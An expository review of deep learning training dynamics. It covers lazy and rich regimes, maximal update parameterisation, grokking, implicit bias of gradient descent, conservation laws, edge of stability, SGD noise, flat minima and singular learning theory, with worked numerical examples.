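Simon and colleagues credit the fixed-kernel theory with showing how an architecture leads to a preference for some functions over others, and with accurately predicting average test error on a chosen target from the structure of the inputs. The theory also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get bigger.

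The theory poorly predicts how much data a network needs. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains that kernel regression needs about Dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D input variables. A network that learns features can manage with about D. For a quadratic in 1,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, that is a million examples against a thousand. A random network's kernel treats all input directions alike, and a lazy network has to keep doing so throughout training. If the target depends on only one direction, a rich network can turn its weights towards it.

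The mathematics gets much harder once the kernel changes during training. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the error e changes under gradient flow with squared loss by the equation de/dt = −Me, where M is the current tangent kernel. This equation is exact in both regimes, and M is constant in the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the rate at which M changes depends on the network's second derivatives, their rate of change depends on the third derivatives, and so on. Two networks with the same errors and kernel can therefore learn differently from then on. The paper proposes that random noise in training shifts the kernel towards learning smooth functions fastest, because more weight settings produce them. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, but the noise from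 ordinary small batches isn't.

### Two hundred neurons and three directions

An experiment by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), which Simon and colleagues reproduce, shows the two regimes. A "student" network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three. The inputs have two dimensions, so one can draw each neuron's incoming weights as an arrow. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's arrows grew considerably and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

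A student network in the lazy regime can learn the task with tiny adjustments to neurons that point in random directions. In two dimensions, two hundred random directions cover the space quite densely, so some neurons always point roughly the right way. In a thousand dimensions, almost none would.

Changing the representation doesn't always improve it, however. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) studied two-layer student networks whose target depends on only a few directions in the input, and split the first-layer weights into the part along those directions and the part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part carries no information about the target, but training still changes it, which makes the representation more variable and raises test error. In simulations with ReLU students, freezing that part gave better generalisation than training it. So the benefit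 of rich training depends on which directions the weights move in as well as how far they move.

### Width and the maximal update parameterisation

Lazy training results from how a network's output is scaled as the network gets wider, not from the width itself, although theorists first came across it in very wide networks.

A hidden layer of n neurons sends n contributions to the output. At the start their signs are random and they largely cancel, so their sum has a size of about √n, and the usual recipe divides it by √n to keep the output at a reasonable size. Gradient descent moves all the contributions in a helpful direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by nδ/√n, or √n δ. To move the output by 1, each contribution only has to change by 1/√n, which is 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. This change shrinks towards zero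 as the layer widens. If the sum is divided by n instead, the output changes by δ, so each contribution has to change by about 1 at any width, and training stays rich. The output then starts close to zero, but it can still grow by a normal amount with each step.

The output of the student network above was α/n times the sum over its neurons, so the usual recipe corresponds to α = √n, which is about 14 for 200 neurons and 100 for 10,000. Widening a network with this recipe therefore increases its output multiplier, α.

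Depth involves a similar choice, since one can scale each layer's contribution in a transformer in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings, and that it is not yet clear which large-depth limit matters more.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies the same reasoning to every layer. It specifies how starting weights, multipliers and learning rates should vary with width so that an update to any layer changes the network's internal activity by about the same amount at any width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives a learning rate for hidden layers that is inversely proportional to width. This suits Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron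 with twice as many inputs adds up twice as many coordinated changes, so halving each change keeps the total the same.

If μP keeps training similar across widths, the best learning rate for a small model should also be the best for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found this in transformers trained with Adam. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate changed with width, and wider models sometimes did worse than narrower ones. These wider models also did worse than μP models of the same width, even with the learning rate tuned for each. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) adds that the variance of the starting weights, the multipliers and the learning rate schedule also carry over. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one that would be too expensive to tune. For deep linear networks, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under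 μP* (2025) proved that the best learning rate at any given training step approaches a positive constant as width grows. Under the standard scaling, it shifts substantially.

The scaling argument seems sound for the first part of a training run, but over a long run, how fast representations change also depends on how large the weights have become. Most large runs use weight decay, which helps control their size by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In the standard version for Adam, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Since μP lowers η in wider networks, it also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) pretrained LLaMA language models with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens and found good transfer only with independent weight decay, which multiplies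 the weights by 1 − λ regardless of the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes transfer as mainly an early-training effect unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

### The arrangement of the starting weights

A large output multiplier and large starting weights both make training lazier. The arrangement of the weights matters too, as the lopsided start of the two-weight network suggests.

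In *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023) studied one aspect of how the starting weights are arranged, their effective rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns it can pass on, and the effective rank counts only those it passes on with appreciable strength. Machine learning usually starts with independent random weights, which have high rank. Many neurons in the brain receive similar patterns of input, so their connections may have much lower rank, which motivated the study.

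In both theory and experiments, networks with high-rank starting weights typically changed less during training than those with low-rank weights. High-rank starts also led to lazier learning in recurrent networks (which feed their activity back into themselves) whose starting connections were based on biological data. However, a low-rank start could still lead to lazy learning if its few patterns matched the task and the data, presumably because such a network already represents what the task requires and needs to change little. The same starting weights may therefore lead to lazy learning on one task and rich learning on another.

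### Grokking

The regime can also change partway through training. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning arithmetic sometimes fitted their training data quickly, did badly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly generalised. They called this grokking. Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a shift from lazy to rich training, in which the network first fits the training data using its initial features and generalises only after it learns better ones.

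Kumar and colleagues analyzed this in a small network trained without weight decay. The target is ½(β · x)², which depends on the input only through a single direction, β. Each hidden neuron applies the function h + (ε/2)h² to its input h, so a small ε makes it nearly linear. At the start of training, the tangent kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions of the D input variables and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the eigenvalue for linear functions is 500 times as large. The network therefore begins by fitting its training data largely with linear functions, which are useless for this target, and test loss rises. When Kumar and colleagues split the test loss into exact components, they found that the linear part grew first. Test loss fell only after about a thousand epochs, when the neurons' weights began to line up with β.

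This account predicts that grokking requires a lazy start, a starting kernel that suits the task badly, and a training set of intermediate size. With too few examples the network never generalises, and with a great many, training loss and test loss fall together. The researchers tested the first two conditions by intervening on each:

- Raising the output multiplier lengthened the delay, and lowering it far enough removed the delay. They adjusted the step size so that every network started learning at the same speed, which rules out a general slowdown as the explanation.
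- Keeping the network and the inputs fixed, they replaced the targets with eigenvectors of the starting kernel. With the top eigenvector as the target, the network generalised at once. With the 100th it never did, and with the 70th it grokked.

The multiplier had the same effect on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition and on networks classifying handwritten digits from MNIST. Larger starting weights also lengthened the delay. In a two-layer network, the multiplier and the starting weight size affected relative weight movement and final test loss only through a single combination of the two. This makes it more likely that laziness itself matters, rather than some side effect of the multiplier. Networks whose starting features suited the task worse sometimes ended with lower test loss, because they had to learn new features while the others could rely on their starting ones.

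*Position* (2025), which argues for solving simple linear models before complicated ones, reaches a similar view from the mode-by-mode equations. In those equations, the delay depends on the size of the starting weights relative to the target, so enlarging the target removes it just as shrinking the weights does. On this view, grokking results largely from badly chosen starting weights.

### Other explanations of the delay

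Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay on 90% of the possible pairs. It grokked while its weights grew. This is a direct counterexample to an older explanation, which attributes grokking to a fall in the overall size of the weights, usually through weight decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), for example, proposed that weight decay favours a circuit that generalises over one that memorises, because the generalising circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. The experiment also counts against the idea that grokking comes from instabilities in optimisers like Adam, at least as a general explanation.

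Weight decay can still affect the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase, in which the network converges to the lazy solution, and a slow phase, in which it drifts towards the rich solution while still fitting the training data perfectly. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. This is compatible with the lazy-to-rich account, since weight decay can move the network away from the lazy solution after the training loss has stopped changing the weights. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

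Another candidate cause is compression. Weight matrices usually lose effective rank when networks grok, and some researchers have suspected that this loss causes the networks to generalise. Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, checked the timing in one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. All of them memorised the training data within 250 steps and then took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after that, however late the network reached that accuracy. Chopra also capped the rank of some weight matrices. Capping the MLP's input weights delayed grokking, and capping the embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. A cap can obstruct learning in ways that natural compression doesn't, so the timing is probably the better evidence. Together, the two results make a good case that compression is a consequence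 of grokking.

None of this fully explains why generalisation is so sudden. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, works through a possible explanation by Rubin and collaborators. They calculate the probability distribution over a two-layer network's weights given its training data. At a critical point, a new group of hidden neurons aligned with the useful direction abruptly appears in this distribution. Because the calculation describes an equilibrium, it doesn't show how long a network would take to get there. Kumar and colleagues don't precisely predict the length of the delay either, and they consider the role of Adam-type optimisers in it poorly understood.

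### Looking for features in the kernel

If rich training reshapes the tangent kernel to suit the task, a trained network's kernel might show what the network has learned. *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* tracked the kernel in networks trained to detect whether a few relevant input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. While the networks were overfitting, the kernel's eigenfunctions were largely unrelated to the relevant bits. The top eigenfunctions came to focus on those bits later, around when the networks began to generalise.

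In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tried to use the empirical NTK, the tangent kernel computed at the end of training, to study how networks work internally. In a network trained on modular addition, the kernel's top eigenvectors matched the waves that the network uses to represent numbers, and a sharp drop in the eigenvalues separated these eigenvectors from the rest. The kernel also recovered the known features in toy networks that store more features than they have neurons.

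Some of the kernel's eigenvectors also looked interpretable in a language model with 270 million weights, and the researchers conjectured that the method might work more widely. In modular addition, a gap had opened in the eigenvalues once the network had learned its features, and the eigenvectors had rotated to align with those features. The researchers then turned to theory to find out whether this pattern was general. Lin (*Progress Report*, November 2026) announced that the project was giving the kernel lower priority as a way of identifying features. The close match in modular addition is still striking, but it came from a small network with a very regular task, so it gives little reason to assume that the features of a large language model can be identified from its kernel.

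### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Pretraining a language model changes its representations greatly, but fine-tuning may not. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime. This is plausible because a pretrained model already represents much of what a new task requires, so small weight changes can be enough. The exception that Liu and colleagues found has the same explanation.

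In lazy fine-tuning, the fixed kernel would come from pretraining rather than from a random initialization. Inputs would count as similar under this kernel if the model had already learned to process them with the same weights. The model's earlier training would then largely determine what it learned from a new example and how far this spread to other inputs. Pretrained models mostly kept their rank when researchers fine-tuned them with fresh seeds, which is consistent with lazy fine-tuning but doesn't establish it, since a rich process could also preserve the ranking.

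Fine-tuning that is nearly linear can also drift out of that regime, and a long run with a high learning rate has more chance to do so than a brief one. One can check a particular case by training a linearised copy of the model, in which the slope of the output with respect to each weight stays at its pretrained value, on the same examples in the same order. If the copy and the real model disagree on new inputs, fine-tuning has done more than reweight the features learned in pretraining.

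## Among solutions that fit the data equally well, which does gradient descent reach?

Suppose a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The model fits the example at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), it reaches (3.4, 0.8). On the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4. An implicit bias is a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss.

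### The closest solution to the start

With squared loss, the gradient is the error times the input, so every step in this example moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only reach points of the form (c, 2c). Fitting the data requires c + 4c = 5, so c = 1 and the solution is (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they can only reach points of the form (3 + c, 2c). Fitting the data then requires 3 + 5c = 5, so c = 0.4 and the solution is (3.4, 0.8).

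In both cases gradient descent ends at the point on the line closest to its start, and in linear models generally it likewise ends at the closest solution. With several training examples, the total movement m is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If v is the difference between any other solution and the one gradient descent reached, then v is at right angles to every training input, because both solutions give the same outputs on those inputs. So v is also at right angles to m. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the start to the other solution is |m|² + |v|², which is larger than |m|². When the weights start at zero, gradient descent therefore reaches the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

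The argument holds for any step size and any choice of batches, as long as training converges, but it depends on the learning rule and on the model being linear in its weights. A rule that moves every weight by the same amount, as Adam roughly does, would go from (0, 0) along the direction (1, 1) and stop at about (1.67, 1.67). A neural network is approximately linear in its weights only in the lazy regime.

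### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, which for a correct and confident prediction is close to e^(−m), where m is the output in favour of the right class. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights always lowers this loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during gradient descent, so it is more useful to describe the solution by the direction they approach.

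For example, suppose w · x has to be positive on the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3), and the loss is the sum of e^(−w·x) over the two. Starting from zero, the weights first move along (5, 3), about 31° from horizontal. But the loss on (4, 3) soon becomes negligible, after which (1, 0) supplies nearly all of the gradient. Under gradient flow, w₂ levels off at about 0.30, while w₁ keeps growing like the logarithm of time. The weight vector is 2.5° from horizontal at time 1,000 and 1.2° at time 1,000,000. It approaches but never reaches the horizontal direction, which maximizes the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

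Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction when a linear classifier can separate the classes. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) explains that the limit is the same for every starting point and every small enough step size, but the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why continuing to train a classifier can help long after it has stopped making errors on the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum margin to the minimum norm in regression, since each picks out one solution from infinitely many. In regression, however, the starting point permanently affects which solution gradient descent reaches.

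*Position* describes how Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR images and found that the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the networks had fitted the data.

A real training run may stop far from the limit. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that large steps can make early training unstable, which amplifies components of the weights that aren't part of the maximum-margin solution. These components then fade only partially, and a larger step size can leave more or less of them, depending on the data and the initial weights. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Adam's bias toward wide margins also depends on how the learning rate changes during training.

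### Small starting weights and sparse solutions

Writing the same linear model in a different way can change which solution gradient descent prefers. Return to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, but replace each weight with a product, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. Start both a's at some value A and both b's at 0, so that the model computes f(x) = 0 whatever A is. Solving the gradient flow equations gives

wᵢ = (A²/2) sinh(xᵢτ)

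where xᵢ is the training input and τ grows until the model fits the example. The function sinh is almost a straight line for small values and exponential for large ones.

| Starting value A | Final w₁ and w₂ | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 and 2.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 and 2.46 | 0.08 |

With a large A, τ stays small, and the model reaches the same minimum-norm solution as before. With a small A, both products have to grow many times over. The second grows at twice the exponential rate because its input is twice as large, so it fits the example almost alone. As A shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. Such solutions are typically sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero. A small A therefore helps the model find the true rule if that rule uses only a few inputs, but if the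 rule depends slightly on many inputs, the minimum-norm solution may well be better.

For matrices, the counterpart of sparsity is low rank. Consider a 2 × 2 table with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?). A model with a separate weight for each entry never receives a gradient for the missing one, so that entry stays at its starting value, say 0. If the table is instead the product of two matrices with small random starting weights, one mode grows well ahead of the other, as in the bird network. This mode can fit all three known entries by itself, because the second row can be twice the first. Once it does, there is no error left to make the other mode grow. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the missing entry comes to 4.

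Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved a related result for a nonlinear network. The target is a linear function, which two ReLU neurons can express if they point in opposite directions, one handling positive values and the other negative ones. A wider network can express it in infinitely many ways, many with neurons pointing in other directions. If the starting weights are small enough, training on one example at a time brings every neuron arbitrarily close to one of the two opposite directions. The starting weights still determine how much each neuron contributes.

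### Symmetries and conserved quantities

Under gradient flow, the lopsided two-weight network stays lopsided, since a² − b² never changes. To derive this, let e = ab − 1 be the error on the training example. The gradient flow equations are da/dt = −eb and db/dt = −ea, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−eb) − 2b(−ea) = 0

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant because of a symmetry. Multiplying a by a number slightly above 1 and dividing b by the same number moves the weights in the direction (a, −b) without changing the function, so the loss doesn't change either. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction. Since gradient flow moves the weights only along the gradient, they never move partly along (a, −b), which is the only way a² − b² could change.

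Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, applied this reasoning to three symmetries that are common in neural networks:

- **Rescaling.** Lebeurrier and colleagues used this symmetry of ReLU neurons to choose better starting weights. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the sum of squares of a neuron's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights.
- **Scale.** Batch normalisation adjusts a neuron's input to a standard mean and spread, so the overall size of its incoming weights has no effect. Gradient flow conserves this size.
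- **Translation.** The softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, ignores any constant added to all of them. Gradient flow conserves the corresponding sums of weights.

Noether's theorem is a similar principle in physics, and *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives the conserved quantities from a version of the theorem with friction. But symmetries and conserved quantities correspond more loosely here than in physics. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every independent conserved quantity comes with a symmetry, while some symmetries add no new conserved quantity. A two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 matrices has four independent symmetries and only three conserved quantities. The extra symmetry rotates the hidden layer. The gradient is at right angles to this rotation too, but the rotation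 gives no conserved quantity because it is not the direction of steepest increase of any function of the weights.

### How real training breaks the conservation laws

Gradient descent takes finite steps. In the two-weight network, a little algebra gives the exact effect of one step:

(a² − b²) after the step = (1 − η²e²) × (a² − b²) before it

So each step makes the network slightly more balanced as long as there is some error and η|e| is small. From the lopsided start (2, 0.005), with a step size of 0.1, a² − b² falls from 4.00 to about 3.94 by the end of training. In contrast, every finite step makes weights with a scale symmetry longer. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the gradient is at right angles to the weights.

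Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how the conserved quantities change with finite steps, small batches, momentum and weight decay, and checked them on VGG-16, an image network. The conserved quantities, which combine weights, changed smoothly even though individual weights moved erratically. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extended the correction for finite steps to all orders, and criticised the earlier analysis for an overly optimistic assumption about gradients.

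Weight decay removes the imbalance even with tiny steps. If it shrinks both weights at a rate λ, then a² − b² decays as e^(−2λt), including after the network has fitted its data. Noise can also remove the imbalance. If we add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the target at every step, the error never settles at zero, so each step keeps multiplying the imbalance by 1 − η²e². At a step size of 0.1, the imbalance halves every few hundred steps, and the network drifts along the curve of solutions towards (1, 1). The noise changes which weights the network reaches without changing the function that best fits the clean target.

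*Learning the identity* (2026) tested a prediction of this kind in small two-layer linear networks with shortcut connections, trained to reproduce their two inputs. The noise in one output had variance λ and the noise in the other 2 − λ. The theory predicts that the layers' effective strengths along the quieter direction settle at λ^(1/4) and λ^(−1/4), or 0.1 and 10 when λ is 0.0001. The strengths in the experiments came close to these values, and closer at the smaller of two learning rates. With no noise in one output, the network has no finite solution to settle at, so the first layer's strength drifts towards zero and the second's grows without bound.

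### The edge of stability

Finite steps have a much larger effect where the loss landscape is sharply curved. Along one direction with curvature S, the loss near a minimum is about ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom of the valley. The slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent changes x to

x_new = (1 − ηS)x

At a step size η of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights jump from side to side but settle down. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

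Training often crosses this threshold and still succeeds. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which a vision transformer learned to classify a subset of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01 and full-batch training, which computes each gradient from all the data. Sharpness, the largest curvature, rose to the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss went up. But the sharpness suddenly fell below the threshold, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long term. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

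The rise in sharpness is the less well understood part. Simon and colleagues report that it provably happens in deep linear networks, but nobody has explained it quantitatively in realistic networks.

The fall comes from a term that standard analyses leave out. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the most sharply curved direction and x the current displacement along it. Expanding the loss to third order gives the gradient at the displaced point:

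∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The second term causes the oscillation by pushing the weights back across the valley, but it averages out because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The third term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative. It points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest, and gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which lowers the sharpness. This effect is stronger when the oscillation is larger.

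The two-weight network goes through one such cycle if it starts at (4.6, 0.3) with a step size of 0.1. On the curve of solutions its sharpness is a² + b², which starts at about 21, just over the threshold of 20. The error switches sign at every step and grows in size from 0.38 to 0.95 over 13 steps, so the loss rises about sixfold. Each step also multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²e², which reduces both the imbalance and the sharpness. The oscillation then dies away, and the sharpness settles at about 18.6. Gradient flow from the same start would have ended at 21.2, so the step size determines which solution the network reaches here.

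### What the central flow predicts

The oscillations themselves are hard to predict, especially when several directions are at the threshold together. Cohen and colleagues model their average path instead. With one unstable direction, the equation for this central flow is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, which leaves only one possible value:

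σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

The flow goes downhill on the loss but removes the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness further. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up training and also confines it to a smaller, flatter part of the landscape. The model also predicts the average height of the jagged loss curve, which is the loss at the centre of the oscillation plus σ²/η.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the model is how well it matches real runs. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on CIFAR-10 images or a sorting task. Central flows generally stayed close to the real weights over long runs, while gradient flow drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. Central flows also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The match was worse at high learning rates, after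 very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other non-smooth operations. It was also often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than with squared error. The networks were small because central flows take a lot of computation.

One experiment comes close to directly testing whether the sharpness penalty affects training. It compared the central flow of RMSProp, an optimizer related to Adam that adjusts each weight's step size separately, with and without the penalty, from the same starting point. Without the penalty, the weights moved into more sharply curved regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. So the penalty can make training faster overall, even though it works against the direction that reduces the loss fastest at each moment.

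*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended central flows to momentum methods, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay). It distinguishes three time scales. The weights jump from side to side at every step, the oscillation grows and shrinks over a longer period, and the centre of the oscillation drifts slowly. A central flow averages over the first two. The paper's alternative, a rod flow, tracks the midpoint of two successive weight settings and the distance between them. This averages over only the first time scale, so a rod flow can reproduce the bursts of oscillation as training reaches the edge of stability.

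The large movements at the edge of stability contribute little to learning. During training, the gradient lies mostly along the few most sharply curved directions, but when *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* kept only the part of each update along those directions, the training loss stopped falling.

### Noise from small batches

Gradient descent on small batches is known as stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The noise in its gradients is strongest where the landscape is most curved. In linear regression with half the squared error, the curvature matrix H records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The gradient from one example is its error times its input, so it also fluctuates most in the directions where inputs vary most. For Gaussian inputs, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) gives the covariance of this noise as

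(s² + δᵀHδ)H + Hδδᵀ H

where s² is the variance of the noise in the targets and δ is the distance of the weights from the right ones. Close to the solution δ is small, and what remains is s²H, which is exactly proportional to the curvature. Other researchers had measured a similar relationship in simple networks, and *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) found it in image-generation models too.

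*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that this kind of noise tends to push the weights out of sharply curved regions and let them settle in flatter ones. The review also describes a dispute about whether gradient noise contains rare, very large jumps. In language models, such jumps may come from the uneven frequencies of words rather than from SGD itself.

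According to Simon and colleagues, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size often leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged for the same number of training examples, while raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size strengthens the bias toward low curvature.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes another effect, in which SGD with a small learning rate acts as if the loss also penalized large gradients within each batch. If a classifier has started to associate snow with dogs because of a few photographs of huskies, batches without those photographs don't reinforce the association, so training can move the weights away from it. This is plausible, but the penalty itself probably has only a minor influence. In full-batch training, Cohen and colleagues found that adding a similar penalty to gradient flow only slightly improved its predictions below the edge of stability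 and didn't make them accurate at the edge.

### Does flatness explain generalisation?

Many researchers think flat minima generalise better. The usual reasoning is that the loss landscape for new data is a slightly shifted version of the one for the training data, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Experiments have repeatedly found that flatness correlates with good test performance.

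*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes a serious objection from Dinh and colleagues. The two-weight networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100 respectively. Rescaling can also change the sharpness of any ReLU network without changing the function it computes. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on all data, and so generalise identically, while differing in sharpness by an arbitrarily large amount.

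One way to answer the objection about rescaling is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling can't affect. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. It cites Petzka and colleagues, who found that relative flatness had one of the strongest correlations with a small gap between training and test performance among the measures they considered. But this correlation doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation, because something else, such as the simplicity of the function, could produce both.

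The other reply comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights and so steers training towards flat regions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that the method has consistently improved generalisation across a range of architectures and datasets. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it comes from changing how networks are trained and observing the effect. But the method alters every update, so the improvement may not come from flatness itself. It also measures distance in the raw weights, so the same objection about rescaling applies.

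The objection does rule out the claim that the raw sharpness of a finished network makes it generalise, since one can change the sharpness without changing any prediction. During training, however, sharpness affects how the network responds to the next step. The rescaling by Lebeurrier and colleagues, for example, left a convolutional network's function unchanged but improved its later test accuracy. Flatness could therefore matter mainly by affecting the path that training takes. The central flow shows how the learning rate limits sharpness along that path, but as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain how the limit affects what the network learns.

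### Amplifying irrelevant directions

The implicit bias of SGD can also make generalisation worse. In the student networks that Demir and Dogan studied, training the first-layer weights in directions irrelevant to the target raised test error. Their analysis suggests that this happens because, over many steps, the neurons' weights in these directions come to share a pattern. Each training input has a random component in the irrelevant directions, and a step on that input adds a multiple of this component to every neuron's weights, with the multiples depending on the target. The network's output averages over its neurons, which largely cancels independent fluctuations but not this shared pattern.

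In a simulation with 1,000 neurons, the largest of these shared patterns accounted for only about 5.5% of the variance in the irrelevant weights. But its variance was 40% as large as that of the relevant weights, which is enough to matter. Halving the size of the network barely changed the pattern's share per neuron, so the pattern probably isn't just a side effect of small networks. It also doesn't come from memorising repeated examples, because training used each example only once.

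In the experiment that froze the irrelevant directions, the relevant weights grew at about the same rate as under ordinary SGD, so faster learning of the target doesn't explain the lower test error. But freezing also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in overall size, which could account for some or all of the improvement. A further reduced version, with 301 trainable numbers instead of 90,300, had nearly the same test error as the frozen network. These experiments require knowing the relevant directions in advance, and engineers usually don't know them. What a network learns in the irrelevant directions might even help on a new task that depends on them.

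## Does the geometry of the loss landscape decide which solution wins?

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its function, so raw sharpness is a poor measure of simplicity. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures how fast the volume of weight settings around a solution with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered.

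### Many weights, one function

Different parameters can give a neural network the same function, unlike in the simplest statistical models, such as a straight line with a slope and an intercept, where different parameters always give different predictions. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. A model with this kind of redundancy is called singular.

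If a function needs only one of a network's neurons, the weights of the others can vary fairly freely without changing the function, whereas a function that needs every neuron leaves almost no weight free to vary. Simple functions therefore tend to take up more of the space of possible weights.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a number for a single solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume usually follows

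V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases a power of log ε multiplies the right-hand side.) For the loss w₁² + w₂², the good weights fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and halving the tolerance halves the area. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, and halving the tolerance still leaves 84% of the area. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so each fully constrained weight contributes a half.

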